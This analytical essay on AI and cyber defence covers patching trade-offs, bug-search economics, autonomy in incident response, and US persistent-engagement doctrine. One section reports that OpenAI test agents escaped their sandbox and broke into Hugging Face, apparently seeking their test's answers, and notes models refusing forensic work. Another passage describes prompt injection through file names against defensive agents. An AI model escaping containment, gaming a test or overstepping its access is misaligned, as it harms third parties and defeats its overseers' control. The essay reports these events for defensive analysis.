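Halden could shorten its exposure by installing every patch as soon as it appears, but patches sometimes break things. In mid-November 2026 a series of outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other organisations. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. There was no evidence that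 the outages were connected, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its own. Only the NSA's case supports a link between hurried patching and an outage, but it shows that even an organisation with exceptional technical staff can have such an outage.

Installing a patch without testing it can be worthwhile when attackers are already using the flaw, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose Halden can install a patch at once or test it for a week first. One untested patch in 200 stops the trucks for a day, which costs $50,000, and the week of testing would catch the fault. Installing at once therefore costs $250 per patch on average. If attackers are using the flaw, waiting a week gives them a 1% chance of a break-in that costs $1 million, so waiting costs $10,000 on average.

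For a flaw that attackers are known to use, Halden should clearly install the patch at once. For a flaw picked at random, with a 1.4% chance of being one that attackers use, waiting costs only $140, so Halden should test first. Installing at once becomes the better choice when the share of flaws that attackers use reaches 2.5%. Systems that automatically turn patches into attacks could raise the share above that level, at least for programs that face the internet.

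Halden can also make quick patching less risky. It could install each patch on a spare upload server, test that server with a few documents, switch customers over, and switch back if errors appear. Software could do this in minutes without asking anyone. It would score high on speed and would need standing permission to replace the program on one server, but its objective and steps could stay fixed. The dispatch system is harder to fix because a fault there stops the trucks, and its vendor no longer exists to supply patches.

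### When cheap search favours defenders

Murphy and Stone summarise an argument by Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) that when attackers and defenders both search harder for flaws, attackers benefit at first but defenders benefit eventually. A program that never changes contains a limited number of flaws. When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives attackers more to use. When both search thoroughly, defenders have already found nearly everything the attackers find.

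Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds the same share of them, and defenders fix some of those they find before attackers can use them. If each side finds a share *p* and defenders fix a share *f* of their finds, attackers are left with 100 × *p* × (1 − *f* × *p*) usable flaws:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Defenders fix everything they find | They fix half | They fix 12% |
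|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 | 87 |

In the first column of results, better search helps attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and then it helps defenders. In the other two columns, it never helps defenders. Under the formula, better search starts to help defenders before each side finds every flaw only if defenders fix more than half of what they find. Glasswing's fix rate is 12%, and at that rate, giving everyone a better scanner would make the scanned software less secure. The rate may rise, because many of Glasswing's reports are recent and maintainers may still act on them.

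If attackers and defenders use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, so defenders' fixes would leave attackers with fewer flaws than the table shows. The table is also too pessimistic in treating all flaws alike, since maintainers can fix the most dangerous first. But it may be too optimistic in counting a flaw as fixed when the patch comes out, because Halden remains exposed until it installs the patch.

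Real programs also change, and Murphy and Stone note that new features, suppliers' updates and even security fixes can add flaws. Suppose developers add 20 flaws a month to a program and defenders remove 10% of the total each month. The total settles at about 200, where removals match additions. If defenders remove 50% a month, it settles at 40. If AI then doubles the amount of new code, and with it the number of new flaws, the total rises to 80. Defenders who only remove flaws from released code can keep the number low but can't bring it to zero.

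Developers can do better by scanning code before they release it, when outsiders haven't seen it. Google's AI found a flaw in the database program SQLite in time for developers to fix it before release. This is probably the greatest advantage that easy search gives defenders, because nobody has to install a patch for a flaw that never shipped. Scanning before release works best for a company with a controlled release process and good tests. It helps least with Halden's dispatch system. Nobody is adding code to that system, so its flaws are limited in number, but they will stay there however easily somebody finds them.

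### Measuring who is winning

The number of flaws that AI finds is a poor measure of who is ahead, because it rises both when defenders search better and when developers write worse code. Researchers could learn more by tracking a random sample of, say, 1,000 flaws and recording when each was discovered, when a fix came out, when half of the affected machines had the fix, and when a working exploit first appeared. Suppose that in one year exploits appear after five days and half the machines have the fix after 40. If exploits appear after two days the next year and half the machines have the fix after ten, attackers have become faster, but defenders have gained because the gap has shrunk from 35 days to eight.

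Researchers could also estimate how many flaws remain in a program by comparing two independent searches. Suppose one team finds 60 flaws and another finds 50, with 30 in common. The first team found 30 of the second team's 50 flaws, or 60%, so its own 60 are probably about 60% of the total, which would then be about 100. Together the teams have found 80, so about 20 remain. If both use similar AI models, their findings will overlap more than those of independent teams would and the estimate will be too low, so the teams should use different methods. Researchers could repeat the exercise every six months to tell whether defenders are removing flaws faster than new code adds them.

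Neither measure would show whether fewer attacks succeed. To find that out, insurers or governments would have to count break-ins through software flaws per thousand companies, and separate those that used zero-days from those that used flaws with a patch available. If zero-day break-ins fell while break-ins through patchable flaws rose, companies like Halden would gain more from a complete inventory and a spare server than from another scanner.

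## How much autonomy live response to an intrusion needs

If an attacker reaches Halden's upload server before the patch does, the company has to respond with the intruder already inside. A response has five steps: detecting unusual activity, judging whether it is an attack, containing it, removing the intruder, and restoring what they damaged. Responders often repeat these steps, because removing an intruder from one machine may reveal that they also control another. Fixed rules, AI services, people and agents can each do part of every step:

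| Step | Fixed rule | Bounded AI service | Person | Goal-directed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Flags known signs, such as the upload program opening a command prompt | Connects weak signals from many machines | Notices things no tool was set up to find | Chooses where to look next, for months if necessary |
| Judge | Applies a threshold, such as three machines encrypting files within a minute | Estimates how serious an alert is | Knows that payroll always runs late on the 30th | Keeps investigating until the evidence is clear |
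| Contain | Locks one account or disconnects one machine | Picks one action from an approved list | Decides whether to stop the trucks | Combines actions and changes them as the intruder moves |
| Remove | Deletes a known malicious file | Lists every password and machine the intruder touched | Decides which passwords to replace | Searches for remaining footholds and closes them |
| Restore | Reinstalls a machine from a clean copy | Checks backups for tampering | Decides which systems come back first | Plans and carries out the whole recovery |

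Companies already rely heavily on fixed rules to respond to intrusions. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) notes that automated playbooks isolate or reinstall machines without a person's involvement when they detect a known sign of attack. AI agents usually have less freedom in defence than in attack. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that defensive agents often need a person's approval. Requiring approval is sensible because a mistaken response can shut down the company it is meant to protect.

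### Minutes to spread, days to notice

Intruders take 29 minutes on average to reach a second machine, and they are also stealing data faster. The security firm Palo Alto Networks found that the fastest quarter of attacks copied data out four times as fast as a year earlier (cited in Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026). But in the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2024, the median time from entry to detection was 11 days.

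These figures come from different sets of intrusions, but the gap is large enough to affect where autonomy would help. Suppose Halden takes 11 days to detect an intruder and 30 minutes to respond. Software that responded instantly would shorten the intruder's stay by about 0.2%. If Halden detected the intruder within a minute, the same software would shorten the stay by more than 95%. Fast automatic action is therefore most useful to companies that already detect intruders quickly.

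Like a year-long threat hunt, better detection needs time and broad read access, but no permission to change anything. Lazer and colleagues describe AI monitors that follow up an alert by fetching more logs and examining related accounts and machines.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to their test. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* counts 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July. That is about 160 an hour, or 80 in the half-hour that Halden's engineer needs to log in. The campaign lasted four and a half days, about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face's systems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*.

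The agents got in by uploading a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's software run their code. They then collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters of machines over a weekend, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

Hugging Face was already using a language model to sort its security alerts. The system connected several signals and flagged the intrusion, but rated it less serious than it was and didn't alert the staff on call. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) reports that this delayed the company's response. Once involved, the security team identified the component running the malicious code, shut it down and cut off internal network access.

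People seem to have made all the decisions with wide effects. They decided which service to stop and when to cut the network. They also chose to replace credentials even for clusters that the intruders hadn't directly accessed, to rebuild core systems from scratch as a precaution, and to inform the police. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already revoked the stolen credentials when OpenAI asked for help doing so on 20 July.

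AI did most of the investigation. Hugging Face ran analysis agents over the log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved, and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days. The model also helped work out how the intruders had encoded the data they stole, and the team then found about four times as many stolen secrets as before. This mattered because an intruder can return with any stolen password that the defenders miss. The analysis was a bounded service, since the agents answered set questions about a fixed log and didn't need to change any live system.

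*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but they refused much of the work. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. This matters even more for a company that relies on an AI agent to respond, because a refusal could leave it undefended during the attack.

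A more autonomous defender might have shortened the two and a half days, but the alert system had rated the intrusion too low to wake anyone. It would probably also have rated it too low to justify acting on its own. Hugging Face's simpler remedy was to have serious alerts page a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Elastic, which sells security software, claims its existing fixed rules already watch for the kinds of behaviour the intruders showed. This may be true, but Hugging Face also had the signals and misjudged their importance.

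The intruders also did less harm than they could have. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Forlini that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the cloud service, it requested only a simulation. An attacker who wanted to destroy data could have done so long before anyone responded, and might still destroy it in the few minutes it now takes to page someone.

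### Trials in simulated networks

Researchers can't let an untrained agent practise on a company's network during a real attack, so they mostly use simulators. In the first two CAGE challenges, a well-known series of simulations, a software defender protects a small company network from scripted attackers, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023).

The early results favoured defenders trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) reports that one such defender clearly outscored a fixed rule that could only restore machines. In *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a winning entry lost an average of only 8.09 points over 100 steps in its worst setting, when a compromised main server would have lost it 10 points at every step. However, *Beyond CAGE* explains that the designers of the first challenge's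 winner trained one policy against each of two known attackers, and a third to choose between those policies. Halden can't train a defender this way because it can't practise against its intruders before they arrive.

Rice and colleagues audited the fourth challenge, in which several defenders share a larger network. Judged by the criterion of KEEP, a leading learned defender, KEEP's decisions to restore a machine were right 45.6% of the time and those of a hand-written rule were right 65.2% of the time. Yet the rule scored 333 points worse in one comparison. The simulator ignores orders sent to a defender that is still busy with its last task, but it deducts a point for every order to restore a machine, including those it ignores. When Rice and colleagues held the rule's orders until the defender was free, they could no longer tell whether KEEP or the rule did better.

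They also changed the scripted attacker to focus on doing damage, and KEEP's average loss rose about sixfold. A score in this simulator therefore depends heavily on the scoring rules and the choice of attacker. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in real use whose responses were learned this way.

### Trials of language-model defenders

Language-model defenders have faced more realistic tests on working computers. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches between two teams, each with one attacking and one defending agent, all running Claude Sonnet 4. The teams had identical vulnerable machines and 15 minutes to protect their own while breaking into the other. Defenders fixed a flaw in 25 of the 46 cases (54.3%), and attackers got into the other team's machine in 13 (28.3%). *Certifying Ghosts*, by Mayoral-Vilches, cites these percentages as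 the agents' success rates.

The first figure is the share of defenders that patched at least one vulnerability, although Mayoral-Vilches describes it as the share of vulnerabilities patched. A defender could therefore count as successful after fixing one flaw out of five, even if the attacker got in through another.

The defenders no longer led when Balassone and colleagues applied stricter criteria. Eleven defenders (23.9%) fixed a flaw and kept every service fully available, and seven of them (15.2%) also had no intrusion. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%. The defenders often changed settings that weren't vulnerable, including those for remote login, and people had to redirect them. The study was too small to rule out a moderate advantage for either side, so it doesn't show that attackers and defenders are equally matched.

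Later trials used larger practice networks and newer models. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), an attacking agent took over all 16 machines in a military scenario when nobody defended them, and none when a defensive agent did. In a company scenario, the attacker compromised 45% fewer machines and was three times slower when facing the defender. A smaller model detected the attacker ten times as fast in the same scenario, but it didn't replace the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

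These defenders also hardened the machines, often in the first few minutes, so the trials don't show how much of the benefit came from live response. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the smaller model's success in the military scenario to hardening that was already in place. Mayoral-Vilches also reports that in a test of Alias Robotics' own product on two robots, attackers achieved 14% of their objectives instead of 79% on one robot, and 8% instead of 75% on the other. This test has the same problem, because it doesn't separate the effect of the product's AI agent from that of its firewall and other conventional protection.

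*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested a more restricted design. A language model reads a limited set of data and requests an action, and ordinary software accepts the request only if the action is on a list written in advance. The system contained an imitation ransomware attack on a small network in 13 of 18 trials. In four of the others, the software rejected the model's report because it broke the required format, and in one the model requested no action. Because no action was taken in these five trials, there was no risk of shutting down the wrong machine, but the attack was not stopped.

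### Decoys

Decoys make an intruder much easier to recognise. For example, Halden could leave a file of false passwords in a folder that no employee uses. Anyone who tries one of those passwords is very likely an intruder, so a fixed rule can safely lock them out without asking an AI system or a person to judge.

Decoys may work especially well against AI attackers that try everything they find. Suppose an intruder finds 500 passwords, five of which are decoys. Someone who tries 20 at random has a 19% chance of using a decoy, but an agent that tries 200 has a 92% chance. An agent that learns to recognise decoys would avoid them.

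Mittelsteadt and colleagues also recommend agent honeypots, which are whole decoy systems designed to attract AI attackers. The honeypots are mainly for learning how these attackers behave, since there is still very little evidence about it. Honeypots need little autonomy because nobody depends on them for real work.

### When the response does the damage

Intrusions are rare compared with ordinary activity, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose intruders make 20 of Halden's 200,000 logins a year, and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Halden then gets 19 real alarms and about 200 false ones. Locking an account for an hour after each false alarm would be a nuisance, but stopping the trucks each time would be ruinous.

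Attackers can also cause false alarms on purpose. If software locks an account after ten wrong passwords, an attacker can lock out all 400 employees, including the engineer on call, without breaking into anything. Halden's rule for disconnecting dispatch when three machines start encrypting files has the same weakness, because an intruder who controls three unimportant laptops could use it to stop every truck. Halden could keep an emergency account that the lockout rule doesn't cover, and change the disconnection rule to count only machines that have some connection to dispatch.

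A defender with wide permissions is a valuable target. One design in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* gives a single agent full control of every machine, so an attacker who captured that agent would control the network too. If the agent is a language model, the attacker may not need a password, because the model has to read file names, emails and logs that the attacker can write. A file name could contain a false instruction to unlock an account, for example. Shahriar and colleagues found that a model's safety training doesn't reliably carry over once the model has tools and memory, and that no single type of defence works well against every attack on such agents. Halden can limit the damage by letting the model only request actions, as in PocketAgents, and by excluding the most powerful permissions from what it can request.

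Defensive software can cause widespread damage without an attacker or any AI. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers new data for recognising attacks. The data referred to 21 values, but the program supplied only 20, so it read past the end of its memory and crashed Windows. About 8.5 million machines failed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't start properly to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. The failure was worldwide because the company had sent the change almost everywhere at once.

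The obvious precaution is to try a change on a few machines first. This is easy for a weekly update but harder during an attack, because an intruder can keep spreading while the defender waits to see whether those machines still work.

### Actions approved in advance

A middle course is to let software act immediately, but only in ways that people have already approved and can easily undo. Halden might approve these actions:

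- Lock any ordinary account for an hour.
- Disconnect any office computer until nine the next morning.
- Shut down the upload server until an engineer restarts it.

The first two end automatically unless someone extends them, so a false alarm at midnight does little harm even if nobody wakes up. Halden can also require a person's approval after the tenth machine, and give engineers a stop control that the software can't disable. This arrangement scores high on speed but low on permissions, and people still set the objectives. It would handle most of the urgent decisions in the Halden attack.

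It works less well when actions are harder to undo than they look. Reinstalling a machine takes minutes, but it erases the traces that would have shown where the intruder went next. Reconnecting a freight dispatch system at noon doesn't undo the delays to that morning's deliveries.

The approved list can also leave out the action that a defender needs. The intruders at Hugging Face rebuilt their access when defenders closed a path, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. ZenML reports that the intruders passed commands and stolen data through public text-sharing sites and datasets on Hugging Face itself. Blocking every suspicious outside address would have missed the datasets, and blocking all datasets would have shut out the company's customers, so somebody had to work out which part of the system to stop.

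Prior approval also doesn't help if the alarm never goes off or is rated too low to trigger an action. An action that expires in the morning protects Halden only if an engineer has dealt with the cause by then.

Even an agent that chooses its own steps to follow an intruder from route to route could take all its actions from the approved list. It would need to run longer and have more freedom to plan than a fixed rule, but it would not need wider permissions. Halden would need to widen its permissions only if no combination of approved actions could stop the intruder.

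### Testing whether defenders need more freedom

Researchers could test this by building many copies of one company network, with the same hardening and the same detectors, and assigning one of four defences to each copy at random:

- Fixed rules, with an engineer on call.
- A bounded AI service that picks one approved action for each alert, with the same engineer.
- A goal-directed agent limited to the same approved actions, with the same engineer.
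- The same agent with full control of every machine, and the same engineer.

The three AI defences should use the same model, so that comparing the second defence with the third shows the value of choosing steps freely, and comparing the third with the fourth shows the value of wider permissions. The researchers should also randomly set the engineer's delay to five minutes, 30 minutes or eight hours. Each trial should last weeks and include ordinary office work, because such work causes most false alarms. The attackers should include human teams and AI agents, and some should know how the defence works and earn a reward for making it shut down the company.

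The researchers should add up all the losses, whether the attacker or the defender caused them. Suppose the average loss per intrusion is:

| Engineer's delay | Bounded service | Agent, approved actions | Agent, full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $40,000 | $38,000 | $70,000 |
| 8 hours | $300,000 | $120,000 | $125,000 |

In these invented results, letting the agent choose its steps makes little difference when an engineer responds within half an hour, but saves $180,000 per intrusion when nobody is available overnight. Full control makes things worse in both cases. The researchers would need hundreds of trials to be confident of this, since one hijacked agent with full control could cost more than all the other intrusions together. Halden could then compare the $180,000 with the cost of a night shift. If it expects one intrusion every three years, the agent would save about $60,000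 a year, probably less than the cost of an engineer every night.

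## Whether operating continuously in attackers' networks reduces attacks

During an intrusion, Halden can act only on its own machines. The group that attacked it keeps its servers and skills, and can try another freight company the following week. Governments can go after the group by wiping its servers, cutting it off from the machines it has infected, or reading its plans in advance. Since 2018, the US military has held that it should do this continuously, without waiting for a serious attack.

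### The argument against waiting

In *Cyber Persistence Theory*, Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett make the fullest case for operating continuously in attackers' networks. They argue that states have misapplied ideas from war and coercion to a contest that mostly stays below the level of war. Unlike an army, which has to cross a border, hackers can reach a computer on the other side of the world at any moment, and most computers have flaws. Rival states are therefore in "constant contact", whether or not they want to be.

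A state can use cyber campaigns to keep taking things from its rivals in amounts too small to justify a war, and the gains add up. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2021), in *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for U.S. Cyber Strategy*, cite reports that North Korea stole $2 billion this way between 2016 and 2019, more than three times what it had made from counterfeiting in four decades. They argue that threats of punishment don't stop such campaigns, because attackers can stay just below any line a government draws.

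Waiting for each attack also has drawbacks. In 2017, attackers used one exploit, EternalBlue, for ransomware, a destructive attack disguised as ransomware, a banking trojan and a cryptocurrency miner, all within about six months. A government that waited for each attack before responding would have been late every time. Fischerkeller and Harknett conclude that in cyberspace "restraint is punished rather than rewarded", although they accept that threats seem to prevent attacks as damaging as an act of war.

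Their remedy is to keep the initiative by exploiting rivals' weaknesses and removing one's own, so it includes hardening. Kramer and colleagues, who also want a plan for offensive campaigns, say the United States won't be able to counter its adversaries without resilient systems.

This argument is stronger as an explanation of why threats fail than as evidence that continuous operations would succeed. Attacks on the United States grew while it relied on deterrence, but the number of computers worth attacking also grew. If taking the initiative brings an advantage in cyberspace, it does so for everyone. Two rivals who both followed the theory might each learn more about the other and lose more secrets, with no fall in attacks.

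### From Cyber Command's doctrine to the 2026 strategy

Persistent engagement, defend forward and hunt forward have different meanings, though people often treat them as synonyms. Persistent engagement is the general doctrine that a state should operate continuously against its adversaries, including outside its own networks. Defend forward is the Pentagon's policy of acting against an attack where it originates. In a hunt-forward mission, a US team searches another government's networks for intruders at that government's invitation. The mission is defensive even though it takes place abroad, and the team never has to enter an adversary's machine.

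The doctrine dates from spring 2018, when U.S. Cyber Command's *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority* proposed to shape adversaries' behaviour through "persistent integrated operations". Later that year, the Department of Defense (2018) adopted defend forward, which it described as disrupting or halting malicious activity "at its source", even when it falls short of armed conflict. A presidential order and an act of Congress gave Cyber Command more freedom to carry out such operations. The *2023 DOD Cyber Strategy Summary* reported "a significant number" of defend-forward operations since 2018 but did not say how many.

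*President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, which the White House published in March 2026, uses none of the three terms but keeps the idea. It commits the government to defeating adversaries "before they breach our networks and systems". It also goes further, calling for incentives for private companies to disrupt adversaries' networks and for the use of agentic AI to "securely scale network defense and disruption".

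The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) took this to mean that companies would engage attackers directly and independently. It listed questions the White House had left open, including who would approve targets and whether companies would be liable for mistakes. The promised action plan had not appeared when the service published its assessment five days after the strategy.

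Japan has chosen a narrower version of the American approach. Under its active cyber defence law of May 2025, police can enter and disable a server that attackers are using, even abroad, and the Self-Defense Forces can do so in the most serious cases. An independent commission must normally approve this first. The law also lets the government analyse some internet traffic data, but not the content of messages. Japanese officials need a particular threat before they act against a server, whereas under the American doctrine, ongoing competition with adversaries is reason enough to operate in their networks.

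### How long disruption lasts

The first well-known test came in November 2018, when Cyber Command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans on social media to inflame political arguments. According to the Los Angeles Times (2019), the outage lasted through the day of the US midterm elections and for about a day afterwards. In the preceding weeks, US operatives had also messaged the agency's staff and Russian military hackers, letting them know that the Americans had their real names.

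Most of this comes from anonymous US officials, who had an interest in describing a success. BBC Russian's sources inside the agency gave some independent support, saying the attack had wiped servers in its US department, according to Global Voices. That confirms the attack but not its effect on the election. Senator Mike Rounds credited Cyber Command with preventing Russian interference, while Thomas Rid, a professor of strategic studies, expected a "pinprick" that would annoy more than deter. The operation may have met its immediate aim of stopping the agency from casting doubt on the results while officials counted the votes, but nobody outside the agency knows what it would otherwise have posted.

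The evidence is better for TrickBot, a network of infected computers that a Russian criminal group used to spread ransomware, because security companies were watching it. In September 2020, infected machines began receiving new settings that pointed them to 0.0.0.1, an unreachable address, for instructions. Machines that applied these settings could no longer receive commands from the criminals. KrebsOnSecurity attributes the operation to Cyber Command and reports that it lasted about ten days and also added millions of fake victim records to TrickBot's database.

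Microsoft then obtained a court order against the servers that controlled the network. According to Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020), the company and its partners disabled 62 of the 69 servers they had first identified. The group tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft disabled all but one of those. By 18 October, 120 of the 128 servers were down.

These figures measure damage to TrickBot rather than protection for its victims. CrowdStrike's *WIZARD SPIDER Update*, which tracks the group behind TrickBot, reports that the malware's activity soon returned to its usual pace. The group also had other malware, and another gang began installing TrickBot on computers it had already infected. CrowdStrike confirmed more than a dozen new ransomware cases after the disruption began. Some researchers were more positive. The Record's *TrickBot Operators Show Signs of Pivoting After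 Takedown Attempt* quotes an analyst who said the criminals had lost access to their existing infections, even though they had started sending spam again.

Both accounts can be true, since a group can lose many of its infected machines and quickly infect new ones. Microsoft also aimed only to keep the group busy until the US election on 3 November, and it saw signs that the group was spending its time rebuilding instead of launching new attacks. But in late October US agencies warned hospitals that criminals were using TrickBot and related malware against them. TrickBot closed only in February 2022, according to a leaked message reproduced by Vulners. That was 16 months after the takedown, too long to say with much confidence that the takedown caused the closure.

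The disruption of LockBit, then the most active ransomware business, seems to have lasted longer. In February 2024, police from ten countries, led by Britain's National Crime Agency, seized LockBit's servers and took over its website. LockBit had a new site running within a week. Even so, the agency reported in May that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%, and that the number of active affiliates, the criminals who rented its software, had fallen from 194 to 69.

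Besides removing machines, the police published details about the affiliates and showed that LockBit had kept data it had promised to delete when victims paid. This gave both affiliates and victims a reason to stop trusting it. However, LockBit still released a new version of its software in September 2025, and some affiliates moved to rival groups. The figures also come from the agency that ran the operation. Worldwide ransom payments, a broader measure, fell by about a third in 2024, according to the analysis firm Chainalysis, but many things could have contributed, including better backups among victims.

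Results in 2025 were just as mixed. In May, Microsoft and law-enforcement agencies seized about 2,300 web addresses used by Lumma, a program that steals passwords, but the security firm Trend Micro found that Lumma's activity was almost back to normal by July. In January, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed PlugX, a Chinese spying program, from about 4,200 American computers by sending it its built-in self-delete command. The spies could still infect the same computers again.

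In its strategy, the White House also claims credit for cyber operations during the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and the 2026 capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, but it gives no details that an outsider could check. These operations supported military action, so they are not evidence that the doctrine reduces cyberattacks.

Hunt-forward missions help in a different way, by collecting malware samples. In 2018, teams in Montenegro, Macedonia and Ukraine helped secure government networks and came back with unfamiliar malware, which private researchers traced to Russian military intelligence. Security companies can use such samples to update their products to detect the malware, so Halden might be protected without knowing where a sample came from. The attackers then have to write new malware. Cyber Command told Congress that it had carried out 22 of these missions in 17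 countries in 2023, and that they had led to the release of more than 90 malware samples. These figures don't measure how many attacks the missions prevented.

### Escalation and allied networks

When the doctrine appeared, Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, wrote in The Cipher Brief that Cyber Command's diagnosis was accurate and its operational model appropriate, but warned that the command had ignored many of the risks. In later work he described the problem in terms of feedback. Persistent engagement assumes that rivals will attack less when they meet resistance, but they might attack more, either to retaliate or because they conclude that all sides now accept more aggressive operations.

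A foothold for watching an attacker looks much like a foothold for attacking, which is part of the danger. If an American team hid software in a Russian telecoms company to get early warning of intrusions, a Russian engineer who found it couldn't tell whether the Americans meant to read messages or to shut the company down in a crisis. A cautious government would assume they meant to shut it down.

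Supporters reply that rivals learn each other's limits through repeated contact. Lonergan (2022) describes this as tacit bargaining, which is supposed to produce an "agreed competition" with shared ideas of what is acceptable. A review of *Cyber Persistence Theory* in War on the Rocks compares it to the understandings the United States and the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Fischerkeller and Harknett also pointed out in 2021 that no state had attacked the United States through cyberspace on a scale that amounted to armed conflict.

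That record is evidence against the idea that such operations quickly lead to war. It is weaker evidence that the doctrine is stabilising, because the same was true before 2018. It also isn't evidence against the more likely danger Healey raises, a steady rise in ordinary attacks.

Max Smeets, who studies military cyber operations, is more concerned about relations with allies. Attackers often rent or hijack servers in third countries, so a team that pursues them may end up on a machine in Germany or the Netherlands. The ally may object to a foreign military acting on its territory, and its own intelligence services may have been secretly monitoring that machine. Smeets cites an American operation against Islamic State propaganda on servers in Germany. The United States informed the German government but did not ask for its consent. An adversary could also route attacks through allied countries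 to cause quarrels between them.

Smeets proposes that allies agree in advance on when they may act on each other's networks. This could work well among allies, and hunt-forward missions already depend on an invitation. But it wouldn't help with servers in countries that refuse to cooperate, and permission is often harder to get where a state most wants to act. Fortune (2020) reported that the internet engineer Paul Vixie doubted the TrickBot takedown could scale because of servers in such countries.

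### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer doubts that cyber operations can achieve as much as their supporters hope. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), he argues that they depend on secretly turning a system against its owner, and that an operator who gains speed, intensity (how much damage the operation does) or control therefore usually loses some of the other two. Working fast leaves less time to study the target. A bigger effect often requires more access, which takes time to gain and raises the chance of discovery.

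His evidence comes from Russian operations against Ukraine. In 2015, hackers who had spent months inside Ukrainian power companies cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers, but only for a few hours. NotPetya, the disguised destructive attack that used EternalBlue, did far more damage in 2017. Its makers also lost control of it, and it spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia.

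The American operations fit this pattern fairly well. Cyber Command kept close control over its action against the Internet Research Agency, and the effect lasted about two days. The false settings sent to TrickBot spread quickly but did limited harm to the group. But Maschmeyer studied a handful of cases from one conflict, so they can't establish how strong the trade-off is elsewhere.

Persistent engagement partly answers his argument. A team already inside an adversary's network has done the slow work before a crisis, so it can act quickly. But the team gradually loses access as the adversary patches flaws and replaces machines, so it has to keep renewing that access. This is a good practical reason to operate continuously, though it also means keeping more of the footholds that worry Healey.

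AI should make the trade-off less severe by speeding up both the search for flaws and the writing of exploits, but it probably won't remove the trade-off. An exploit written in an hour may work as intended and still have unexpected consequences, for example if the machine it disables also runs a hospital's appointments. Finding that out requires knowledge of the particular target, and testing still takes time.

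### What the doctrine requires of AI

"Persistent" refers to how long the activity lasts, and a state can sustain it with people working in shifts. Cyber Command and the National Security Agency assigned 75 to 80 people to their joint effort to protect the 2018 elections. In a separate case that year, on a single day, the FBI seized a web address that Russian hackers were expected to use, the network company Cisco published its analysis of their malware, and an alliance of security companies warned its members. People decided on each of these tasks, and each had a defined end.

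Microsoft's work on TrickBot was also a series of bounded tasks: find a new server, identify the company hosting it, choose the legal route and have the server disabled. People sometimes completed all four in under three hours, and one hosting company acted within six minutes of Microsoft's request. Bounded AI services could do much of the searching and drafting and leave the decision to a person.

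Officials could approve every takedown even in a campaign against 50 criminal groups, although scale is the most obvious reason to automate more. Suppose each takedown stops a group for ten days. Halving the time a group can operate would then take about 18 takedowns a year, or 900 a year for 50 groups. If an official spends two hours checking each one, the checks would take 1,800 hours a year, roughly one full-time job.

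The result changes if the groups also use AI. If they could rebuild in five hours, halving their operating time would take 876 takedowns a year for each group. Checking all the takedowns would occupy nearly 50 people, and a two-hour check would take up much of the time in which a takedown would be useful. Officials could instead approve a category of targets in advance, such as any server that a named group rents from a cooperating company. Software would then act quickly with narrow permissions, as it does when it locks an account at Halden.

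Lost communications are a second reason for autonomy, as with a drone whose radio is jammed. Software hidden in a network with no internet connection can't receive instructions. The best-known example is Stuxnet, the program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant and came to light in 2010. Its makers set its objectives and gave it fixed rules for recognising the right equipment and for what to do there. Those rules mostly kept it from damaging anything else, but it still spread to tens of thousands of computers outside the plant. A more adaptive program might get past an obstacle its makers hadn't foreseen, but it might also do something they would have forbidden.

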